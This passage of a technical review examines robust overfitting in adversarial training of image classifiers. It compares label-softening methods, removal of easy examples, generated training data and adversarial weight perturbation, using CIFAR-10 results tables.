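But an image can be hard to classify even when its label is correct. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks of each of several architectures and examined them at their peak robust accuracy. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 1,559 for a much larger Wide ResNet. Lee and Chung conclude that the limit comes from what a network can represent, not from corrupted data. On this view, "cat" can be the right label for an altered image and still be a harmful target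 for a network that can't detect robust evidence of a cat in it.

However, the number of images a network cannot learn doesn't determine the size of the decline. Dong, Liu and Shang measured a decline of 6.3 points for the same Wide ResNet design and 5.9 for ResNet-18, although the Wide ResNet, being larger, should have had far fewer such images.

Results at perturbation limits above 8/255 are also hard to explain by label noise. A larger limit should make the old labels less suitable, yet the gap narrowed in the runs by Wei and colleagues. A possible reason is that unsuitable labels do harm only once the network fits them, and fitting them gets harder as the limit grows. At 32/255, Dong, Xu and colleagues could not bring robust training accuracy close to 100 per cent even with correct labels.

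### Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training

If memorised hard labels cause the decline, a trainer could prevent it by holding the network to the predictions it made before it began to memorise. Temporal ensembling, the remedy that Dong, Xu and colleagues propose, keeps a running average p̄ of the network's predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it:

$$\bar p \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar p + 0.1\,f(x), \qquad \text{loss} = L(f(x'),y) + w\,\lVert f(x')-\hat p\rVert_2^2$$

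Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the unaltered image, x′ is the attacked image, and p̂ is the average rescaled so its probabilities sum to 1. The weight w rises gradually to 30. According to *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022), the penalty takes effect close to the first learning rate cut, which is about when robust overfitting usually begins.

Suppose the running average for an image labeled "cat" is 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. Raising the network's prediction for cat from 0.6 to 0.9 would reduce the cross-entropy loss by 0.41 but add a penalty of 30 × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 5.4. The total loss is lowest at a prediction of about 0.61, so the label can raise the prediction only slightly above the average. For an easy image with an average of 0.98 cat, the cross-entropy loss and the penalty are lowest at nearly the same prediction.

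Self-adaptive training starts with the hard label as each image's target and, after a set epoch, repeatedly mixes in the network's current prediction. If each update keeps 90 per cent of the old target and the network keeps predicting 0.6 for "cat", the target falls from 1 to 0.96 after one update and to 0.74 after ten. The original label gradually loses its influence, whereas temporal ensembling keeps that label in the loss throughout.

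*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduced the method for ordinary training on data with wrong labels. With 15 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, it usually gave much higher test accuracy than standard training, although it could do worse with networks too small to fit the data. An extension, *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), combined the method with TRADES, starting it at epoch 70, shortly before plain TRADES peaked. The combination considerably reduced the later decline and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 3 points.

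Dong, Xu and colleagues compared several methods, using PGD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One was label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over the others, whatever the image. Another was co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks images with plausible labels for the other to train on. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and all accuracies are percentages.

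| Method | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 47.7 | 41.8 | 5.9 | 84.8 |
| Label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 | 4.6 | 85.2 |
| Co-teaching | 49.6 | 48.5 | 1.1 | 82.2 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 82.8 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.2 | 49.7 | 0.5 | 81.9 |

Self-distillation with weight averaging, which also changes the optimisation, had a gap of 0.6 points.

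Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training raised the best robust accuracy by 2.5 to 3 points, so they did more than prevent robust accuracy from falling later in training. Both lowered final clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points. The paper reports that temporal ensembling gave better robustness than the other methods, which is true at the best checkpoint. At the end of training, self-adaptive training was 0.1 points ahead, a difference too small to matter.

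Temporal ensembling also reduced the gap on SVHN, from 8.4 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack. It reduced the gap less on a larger Wide ResNet, from 6.3 to 2.7 points under 10-step PGD.

### Correcting labels with temperature and interpolation

Dong, Liu and Shang try to estimate the true probabilities directly. They first train a robust network in the usual way. They then adjust its predictions on attacked images in two ways and use them as labels to train a second network of the same design.

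The first adjustment divides the network's raw scores by a temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The second adjustment averages these probabilities with the original hard label, with weight r on the probabilities and 1 − r on the hard label. This helps when the first network misclassifies an attacked image, because it adds probability to the labelled class.

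They prove that when the first network classifies an attacked image correctly, some temperature makes its prediction at least as close to the true probabilities as the hard label is. The true probabilities are unknown, so the proof can't identify that temperature, and they instead choose the T and r that best predict the labels of attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, this gives T = 1.47 and r = 0.8. They compare these tuned values with T = 2 and r = 0.5, which come from earlier work. All results are for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

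| Dataset | Gap, hard labels | Gap, fixed values | Gap, tuned values | Final robust accuracy, hard labels | Final robust accuracy, tuned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.93 | 2.43 | 0.25 | 41.42 | 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 0.12 | 19.75 | 26.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.80 | 0.68 | −0.10 | 15.40 | 18.39 |

Clean accuracy hardly suffered. On CIFAR-10, it ended at 84.5 per cent with the tuned labels and 84.9 with hard ones.

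The fixed and tuned values produce different labels mainly on the images that the first network finds hard. Take a two-class case in which the first network gives the correct class 0.95. The tuned values turn this into a label of 0.90, and the fixed values into 0.91. If the first network is fooled and gives the correct class only 0.30, the tuned label is 0.49 and the fixed one 0.70. The tuned recipe, which uses less confident labels on the hard images, had a much smaller gap.

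Dong, Liu and Shang acknowledge that temperature and mixing improve the labels on average, not image by image, and that the first network's predictions may be poor estimates of the true probabilities. The method also requires a full extra training run.

### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues offer a different explanation of why soft labels help. They argue that training on hard labels makes a network discard features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They call these cross-class features.

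To measure this, they look at the network's last layer, which computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. The list of these products shows how much each feature contributed to the score. They average the lists over the attacked test images of each class, then calculate the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. A similarity near 1 means the network relies on the same features for both classes, and one near 0 means it relies on different features. The class attribution similarity is the sum of the positive similarities.

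On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, this figure was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the best checkpoint and 9.0 at the end. Ten classes make 90 ordered pairs, so the average similarity per pair fell from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end, as robust accuracy declined. When the network was trained on another network's soft labels, the figure changed little between the best and final checkpoints.

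Their explanation is that features shared between classes help early in training, when the loss is high, because wheels, for example, distinguish a car from a bird or a frog. But wheels also raise the score for "truck", and a hard label penalises any probability on that class. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on details found only on cars. It then has fewer other features to use when an attack disrupts those details. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability removes much of the pressure to rely less on wheels.

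They illustrate the argument with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature has average strength μ and random variation σ wherever it is present, and the attacker can change each by ε. Adversarial training with a penalty of strength c on large weights then gives a class's own feature the weight w₁ and each shared feature the weight w₂:

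$$w_1=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon}{c}, \qquad w_2=\frac{\mu-2\epsilon-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{c}$$

w₂ has an extra term because the correct class must outscore the higher-scoring of two other classes, and random variation in the shared features raises that higher score further. As ε grows, w₂ reaches zero before w₁ does. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5, ε = 0.3 and c = 1, w₁ is 0.40 and w₂ is 0.12. Smoothing the labels by 10 per cent raises w₂ to 0.21. Wei and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed w₁, raising w₂ towards w₁ makes the classifier more likely to rank the correct class above any particular other class under attack.

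The model doesn't include training time, so it can't explain why shared features first gain and then lose influence. It also treats all classes alike, so in the model uniform label smoothing works as well as labels tailored to each image. But in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Dong, Xu and colleagues, uniform smoothing removed only about a fifth of the gap.

The measurements show that the loss of shared features accompanies robust overfitting, but not that the loss causes the overfitting. At epoch 10, the network relied on shared features almost twice as much as at the end, yet its robust accuracy was lower. Its measured reliance also fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, so a low value may simply be a symptom of lost robustness. An experiment with only two classes could help, because shared features have no effect on the answer there, as Wei and colleagues point out. If robust overfitting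 still occurred, something else would have to be the cause, such as unsuitable labels.

### Label noise or general regularisation?

Softer labels narrowed the gap in all of these comparisons, but that doesn't prove that label noise caused the gap. With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the correct class's score further above the others. A soft label gives the scores a finite target, and the pushing stops once the network reaches it. This would limit how much the network changes late in training even if every hard label were correct. Temporal ensembling and self-adaptive training also tie the network to its earlier predictions, which slows late changes of any kind.

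Some of the results are hard to explain by general restraint alone. Label smoothing softens every label and left a gap of 4.6 points, while methods that treated images differently from one another reduced it to about 1 point or less. Co-teaching softened no labels and reduced the gap to 1.1 points by leaving out images whose labels looked implausible. Lee and Chung found that soft labels from an overfitted network made robust overfitting worse, while labels from the same network's best checkpoint reduced it.

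All of these comparisons have limitations. A different amount of smoothing might have worked better. Co-teaching changes which images the network sees as well as which labels. An overfitted network is usually more confident about its training images, so its labels differ in softness as well as in content. The results still make it likely that training a network to be fully confident on hard images causes much of the decline. They are weaker evidence that the labels of those images are wrong in the ordinary sense, since a person would normally still see a cat in an attacked photograph of one.

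A more direct test would keep each label as soft as before but change which classes receive the remaining probability. For an attacked cat image labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, the trainer would move the 0.3 to a randomly chosen class, such as "ship". If the gap stayed small, the benefit would come from lower confidence and not from more accurate probabilities. A second version would keep the classes but swap the amounts of softening between easy and hard images, to test whether it matters which images get the softer labels. Neither Dong, Liu and Shang nor Dong, Xu and colleagues report such a control.

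## Experiments that change the training examples

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that the decline disappeared when they trained without the images that were easy for the network. Leaving out the hard images made little difference, though it should have prevented the decline if forcing the network to be confident about those images causes much of it. Other researchers have found that adding enough images also eliminates the decline, even though a fallible model labels them.

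### Removing examples by their loss

Yu and colleagues grouped attacked training images by their loss. A loss of 0.1 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 despite the attack, and a loss of 1.5 means 0.22.

They first trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255 and tested each at its training limit. At small limits, robust accuracy didn't decline, and most training images had small losses. At larger limits it did decline, and many training images had small losses while many others had large ones.

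Either group of images could have caused the decline. The large-loss images distinguished the declining runs from the others, while the small-loss images were unexpected in a run with a strong attack, which is supposed to make images difficult. Yu and colleagues therefore trained at 8/255 and removed one group or the other. Robust test accuracy still fell markedly when they removed the large-loss images, but not when they removed the small-loss images. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a Wide ResNet, and under an ℓ2 limit.

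Some of the small-loss images were already easy before the first learning rate cut, while others became easy only after it. Yu and colleagues removed each set separately and found that the second was mainly responsible for the decline. Their explanation is that as the network becomes more robust, a change of 8/255 becomes too weak to challenge it on these images, and further training on them does harm.

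The results for small and large losses aren't quite comparable, because Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images from the start of training but, to keep the optimisation stable, removed large-loss images only from about epoch 100.

A bigger complication is that an image's loss changes during training, so the set of small-loss examples being removed changes too. The network trains on an image until the image's loss drops below the cut-off, then skips it unless the loss rises again. This stops the network from fitting any image very closely, whether the image was easy or hard to begin with.

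### Minimum-loss training

Skipping images wastes data, so Yu and colleagues proposed keeping them and raising their loss. In each batch, their method trains as usual on attacked images whose loss is above a minimum, ℓ_min, and raises the loss on the rest.

They set the minimum loss at 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and at 4.0 for CIFAR-100. With these values, many images count as "small-loss". On CIFAR-10, the rule applies to an image if the network gives the correct class a probability above 22 per cent, where a uniform guess would give 10 per cent. On CIFAR-100, the probability only has to exceed 1.8 per cent, where a uniform guess would give 1 per cent.

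The method has two versions. The first, loss scaling, multiplies a small loss ℓ by ℓ_min/ℓ, which raises it to the minimum and enlarges its gradient by the same factor. With ℓ_min = 1.5, the gradient for an image with a loss of 0.1 becomes 15 times as large. Yu and colleagues compare this to using a larger learning rate for those images, which prevents the network from fitting them closely even though each update pushes harder to fit them.

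Weight perturbation temporarily shifts the network's parameters in the direction that most raises the loss on the small-loss images, then calculates the loss on those images with the shifted parameters. After this shift, a fit that depends on exact parameter values no longer gives a low loss. For comparison, the table includes an older method that does the same for all images. All results are percentage accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

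| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 | 5.91 |
| Loss scaling, small-loss images | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 | 1.19 |
| Weight perturbation, small-loss images | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 | 0.38 |
| Weight perturbation, all images | 55.54 | 54.64 | 49.94 | 49.69 | 0.25 |

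Loss scaling appears to work when robust accuracy is measured with PGD, but about half of that accuracy is lost under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute this loss to a known weakness of scaled losses against attacks that rescale the network's scores. They included loss scaling only to test their explanation of robust overfitting, but it is a poor test because the network never became very robust.

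Most of the improvement came from the weight perturbation itself, which is a change to the optimisation. Singling out the small-loss images added only 0.8 points at the best checkpoint and 0.6 at the end, compared with perturbing for all images.

Two further tests link the result to the small losses. When Yu and colleagues reversed the adjustments, making small losses even smaller, robust accuracy got worse. Raising the minimum loss from 0 towards 3 steadily narrowed the gap, but robust accuracy peaked at a minimum of about 1.5, and higher settings sometimes made training collapse.

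### Over-memorisation

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* that robust and catastrophic overfitting have a common source. Their evidence includes an experiment with ordinary training, in which they trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs. Shortly after the learning rate cut at epoch 150, the proportion of training images with a loss below 0.2, or a probability above 0.82, suddenly rose by 20 per cent.

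They then stopped training on some of these high-confidence images and compared the final clean accuracy:

| Images removed after the cut | Clean accuracy, final |
|---|---|
| None | 95.16 |
| All high-confidence images | 95.37 |
| Only those already at high confidence before the cut | 94.43 |
| Only those that reached it after the cut | 95.58 |

The differences are small, and repeated runs varied by up to 0.2 points. Still, the pattern matches what Yu and colleagues saw in adversarial training. Images that had been easy all along were useful, unlike those that suddenly became easy.

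The network also remembered the newly easy images after they were removed from the training set, with its average loss on them rising by only about 0.01. Lin and colleagues call this combination of sudden confidence and lasting memory "over-memorisation".

In adversarial training, the network's confidence rose sharply in the same way when robust or catastrophic overfitting began. It also rose sharply on the unaltered images, even though the network had trained only on attacked versions of them. Lin and colleagues ranked the training images by their loss before the attack and again by their loss after it, and the most confident tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 90 per cent. Researchers can therefore identify over-memorised images from their unaltered versions alone.

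Lin and colleagues tested two remedies for catastrophic overfitting and found that both could prevent it. One skips training images whose loss is below a threshold before any adversarial change. The other randomly augments those images, several times if necessary, until their loss exceeds the threshold. On CIFAR-10, one-step training without either remedy ended with 0 per cent accuracy under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 47.1 per cent with skipping and 50.1 per cent with one form of augmentation. On CIFAR-100, another form of augmentation still ended at 0.

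Skipping looks much less effective under AutoAttack. In multi-step training on CIFAR-10, skipping narrowed the gap under 20-step PGD from 7.2 to 3.0 points. Under AutoAttack it widened the gap from 5.3 to 10.0 points, with robust accuracy falling from 42.9 to 32.9 per cent. In one-step training, the network that scored 47.1 per cent under PGD scored 17.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

Lin and colleagues suggest that skipping images may discard useful information. That would not explain why the best accuracy under PGD rose from 52.3 to 55.5 per cent. More likely, the network's scores changed in a way that made PGD less effective, as they did with loss scaling. This weakens the case against small-loss images, because Yu and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for their removal runs.

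Applying an augmentation method called RandAugment to every image left an AutoAttack gap of 4.1 points. Reapplying it to the high-confidence images until their loss rose reduced the gap to 1.8 points. Augmentation gives better evidence than removal that fitting those images too closely does harm, because it keeps every image in the training set.

### Easy images or hard ones

*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) seems to contradict all this. It ranks training images by quality and reports almost no robust overfitting when a network trains on the better half. The overfitting got worse as the experimenters removed fewer low-quality images. Removing images at random left prominent overfitting at every training set size, so the benefit didn't come from having fewer images.

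The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because an image's loss can fall during training even if the image, which largely determines its own difficulty, remains hard. For example, an attack may make a photograph of a cat look like a dog. Before the learning rate cut, the network may give "cat" a probability of 0.15, for a loss of 1.9. Later it may learn some detail peculiar to that photograph and give "cat" a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.1. The image is still hard, but it is now in the small-loss group. More specifically, it is one of the images whose loss has only recently become small, which Yu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found to be the harmful ones.

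This doesn't explain why the decline remained after large-loss images were removed at around epoch 100, which should have taken out many of the photographs that the network would later memorise. Perhaps the images with the highest losses are ones the network never fits, like the thousands that Lee and Chung's ResNet-18s all got wrong. Removing those would change little, and the harm would come from moderately hard images that the network does eventually fit. The removal also left fewer images to train on, which may have offset some of the benefit. Yu and colleagues don't report a run with the same number of images removed at random.

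The finding about small losses is compatible with the view that hard, badly labelled examples cause robust overfitting, but doesn't confirm it. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the newly easy images were hard or mislabelled. Counting them would show whether the two explanations concern the same images.

### Augmentation

The easiest way to vary a network's training data is to alter the images already in it. In the trials by Rice and colleagues, cutout and mixup narrowed the gap but did not beat early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, had more success by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, describe that result and note that the benefit was smaller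 with extra training data. They also say that, without extra data, a scheme Li and Spratling (2023) designed specifically for adversarial training achieves the best robustness among common augmentations.

Even Li and Spratling's scheme stopped helping when extra data was added. Wang and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images and tried six kinds of augmentation. Simple cropping and flipping gave 63.35 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, cutout gave 63.30 and Li and Spratling's scheme gave 63.24. The other three gave between 62.8 and 63.1. Five runs with the same settings had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, so the top three are indistinguishable. Augmentation probably adds little when the network already has a million different images to train on.

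### Pseudo-labelled photographs

Few of the many real photographs available have labels. Carmon and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* with robust self-training, which is adversarial training on both labelled and pseudo-labelled photographs.

The classifier that supplies the labels is not robust and doesn't need to be. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains that it labels unaltered images, on which an ordinary classifier is usually accurate. The robustness comes from the adversarial training afterwards.

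To find out how accurate the labels had to be, Carmon and colleagues trained the labelling classifier on only part of CIFAR-10 and moved the remaining photographs, without their labels, into the unlabelled set. The final network saw the same images every time, so only the quality of the labels changed. With 8,000 true labels out of 50,000, robust accuracy was comparable to that of the best fully supervised method of the time. With 2,000, it was only 2 points lower. (Both comparisons predate AutoAttack.)

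### Generated images

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures resembling its training images. After training on CIFAR-10 alone, it can produce as many new pictures as needed. Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained on such pictures and reached 66.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, 9 points above the previous best result without outside photographs. As late as 2023, the best model on RobustBench trained with outside photographs was only half a point higher. Gowal and colleagues also report that even unrealistic images drawn from simple random distributions improved robustness.

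Wang and colleagues measured how the best-to-final gap depends on the number of generated images. Each run trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with TRADES for 400 epochs of 50,000 images, so a larger collection meant fewer repeats of each image but the same amount of training. All accuracies were measured under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
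| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

As the collection of generated images grew, robust accuracy peaked later, until the peak came at the end of training and there was no decline. For collections of up to a million images, 35,000 of the 50,000 images in each epoch were generated, or 14 million over the whole run. With a collection of 50,000, each generated image was therefore used about 280 times, compared with about 28 times for a collection of 500,000.

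Each original photograph was also used less often in training, about 120 times instead of 400. That can't be the main reason for the improvement, because the run with 50,000 generated images also used the photographs less often and still had a gap of almost 7 points. The collection of 50 million had more images than a 400-epoch run could use, which probably explains why its results were hardly better than those with 5 million.

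As the number of generated images grew, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Without generated images, robust training accuracy ended nearly 60 points above robust test accuracy. With enough of them, the network could no longer fit all the training images closely. A large training set therefore prevents close fitting without the special rule that minimum-loss training uses.

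Generated images also made longer training worthwhile again. With 20 million of them, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8 to 67.3 per cent. Without them, doubling the length to 800 epochs lowered the best result by more than a percentage point.

The quality of the generated images also matters. When Wang and colleagues generated a million images with the diffusion model, robust accuracy was 57.8 per cent using 5 steps, which gives crude images, and 63.4 per cent using 20.

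### Hundreds of millions of images

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, almost always showing each image only once, and fitted a formula to the test loss:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

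N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on image quality. As computation grows, the loss is lowest when N and D increase at about the same rate. According to the fitted values, the best use of a hundred times more computation is to train a network about 9 times as large on about 11 times as many images.

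By this standard, the best network from Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. A network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by almost a point when trained on more images with the same amount of computation. The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The first five rows use the same 70-layer architecture.

| Work | Generated images | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
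|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 64.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 66.11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million | 65.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 million | 67.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.71 |

The last figure was a record in 2024, though later entries on RobustBench may have passed it. The same network had a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent. Another network by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7 per cent under AutoAttack after training only on generated images, although the model that generated them was trained on the original photographs.

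Progress by this route is slow and takes a lot of computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Other ways of using diffusion models may need less computation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training a classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model.

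The 90 per cent ceiling appears to come from the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

This study was small and informal, since the three people were members of the research team. But it suggests that an attack within 8/255 can change what is shown in about 7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images. The theorem by Dong, Liu and Shang could not establish this for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce such images.

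### Imperfect labels do less harm when images are plentiful

All of these networks learned from imperfect labels. Pseudo-labels repeat the labelling classifier's mistakes. Wang and colleagues labelled each generated image with the class they had given the diffusion model, but the image may not match that class. To get their million images, they generated 5 million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter their larger collections this way, and the gap stayed at about zero.

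The attack then adds further mismatch between image and label, since it can alter a generated picture as much as a real photograph. In Dong, Liu and Shang's bound on label noise, the number of training images affects only the small sampling term, so a larger training set doesn't lower the minimum amount of noise. Unsuitable labels remained when the decline disappeared, so they can't cause it alone. The network must also be able to memorise them, which gets harder as the number of different images grows.

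In the earlier example, 70 per cent of the lookalike images show cats and 30 per cent show dogs. If there are thousands of them and the network can't distinguish them, it does best by giving "cat" a probability of 0.7, and the wrong labels average out. If there are only ten and the network trains on each of them hundreds of times, it can memorise every label.

This averaging works only for mistakes that vary from one image to the next. If the labelling classifier calls every Siamese cat a dog, training on more images will reinforce the mistake. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore list an accurate enough labelling classifier among the conditions for generated images to help. They also require the generator to produce realistic images often enough and to rarely produce images that fool the classifier.

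## Experiments that change the optimisation

A trainer can also change how the network's parameters, or weights, are fitted, without changing the images or labels. Most of the benefit of minimum-loss training came from one such change, a temporary shift of the weights. Other changes of this kind nearly eliminate the decline in robust accuracy, and some also raise its peak.

### The weight loss landscape

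The weight loss landscape describes how much the robust loss (the loss on attacked images) rises when the weights change. The landscape is flat where the loss rises slowly and sharp where it rises steeply. Flattening it is different from smoothing the loss with respect to changes in the image, which *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) does for single-step training.

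A network with a single weight w shows why sharpness might matter. Suppose the training loss is c·w² and the test loss is the same curve shifted slightly, c·(w − 0.1)². Training ends at w = 0, where the test loss is 0.01c. This is 0.01 for a flat minimum with c = 1 and 1 for a sharp minimum with c = 100.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) plotted the robust loss while moving a network's weights along random directions. They scaled each direction to the size of the weights, because multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can leave a network's outputs unchanged while making its loss look sharper or flatter. They also attacked the images again after every move. Earlier studies had reused images made against the original network, which underestimates the loss, and had found no clear link between flatness and robustness.

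With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84 per cent on the training images and 43 per cent on the test images. The same pattern appeared with two other architectures, on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under an ℓ2 limit and with smoother learning rate schedules. On SVHN, where robust accuracy peaks early, the sharpening also began at around epoch 10.

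### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang then trained networks to keep the robust loss low even after a harmful change to the weights. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), is the one that Yu and colleagues later restricted to small-loss images. It adds a second maximization to the usual objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\,x_i',\,y_i), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l$$

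Here v is the change to the weights, and v_l and θ_l are the parts of v and θ in layer l. The attacker can change each image separately but must use the same v to raise the loss on the whole batch. Because layers differ in scale, the limit on v_l is proportional to the norm of θ_l. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 can move by at most 0.1.

Each training update has four steps:

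1. Attack the images in the batch with 10-step PGD, as usual.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that most raises the batch's loss. If any layer moves beyond its limit, shrink its change to fit.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the attacked images at these shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the gradient from step 3.

This adds about 8 per cent to the training time. Repeating the first two steps several times before each update helped very little.

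On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 52.8 to 55.4 per cent at the best checkpoint and from 44.4 to 54.7 per cent at the final one. This reduced the gap between the checkpoints from 8.4 to 0.7 points, but final clean accuracy fell from 84.6 to 81.1 per cent. AWP was less effective at closing the gap on SVHN, where 3.3 points remained. Under an ℓ2 limit on SVHN, the gap grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points, although both checkpoints improved.

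AWP also improved robustness less when the network had more training data. It raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1 to 56.2 per cent for a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, but only from 59.5 to 60.1 per cent for one trained with the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, which adds pseudo-labelled images.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones lowered it significantly. It attributes most of the gain from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to suppressing robust overfitting. Wu, Xia and Wang got their flattest loss landscape with a perturbation size of γ = 0.02, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

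*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also tested shifting the weights in random directions. The random shifts had to be 200 times as large to flatten the loss landscape as much as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) did with γ = 0.005. At that size, the network could no longer learn its training images well and robust test accuracy fell, so flatness alone doesn't make a network robust.

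### How closely flatness tracks the decline

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, turned the landscape into two numbers. Write R(θ) for the robust loss on test images. Then

$$\text{average-case sharpness}=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[R(\theta+\nu)\big]-R(\theta), \qquad \text{worst-case sharpness}=\max_{\nu}R(\theta+\nu)-R(\theta)$$

where ν is a change to the weights, again limited in proportion to each layer's norm. For the average case, they took ten random changes of up to half the norm. For the worst case, they searched for the most harmful change of up to 0.075 per cent of it. Lower numbers mean a flatter landscape.

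Average-case and worst-case sharpness both rose with robust test loss once a ResNet-18 began to overfit. Across all the trained networks, the correlation with robust test loss was 0.85 for average-case sharpness and 0.54 for worst-case sharpness. Individually, the two measures therefore account for about 72 and 29 per cent of the variation in robust test loss (the squares of the correlations).

Robust loss can fall, however, with little gain in robust accuracy. With ten classes, a uniform guess has a loss of 2.3. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering the loss from well above this mostly makes wrong answers less confident and corrects few of them. They also plotted average-case sharpness against the rise in robust loss between the best and final checkpoints, and found that networks with a small rise were generally flatter.

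This table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, with accuracies as percentages under AutoAttack. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions, weight clipping keeps every weight within fixed bounds, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to the network's usual activation function.

| Method | Robust training accuracy, final | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
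|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 8.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 90.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 7.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| SiLU | 94.4 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 6.3 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 7.2 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
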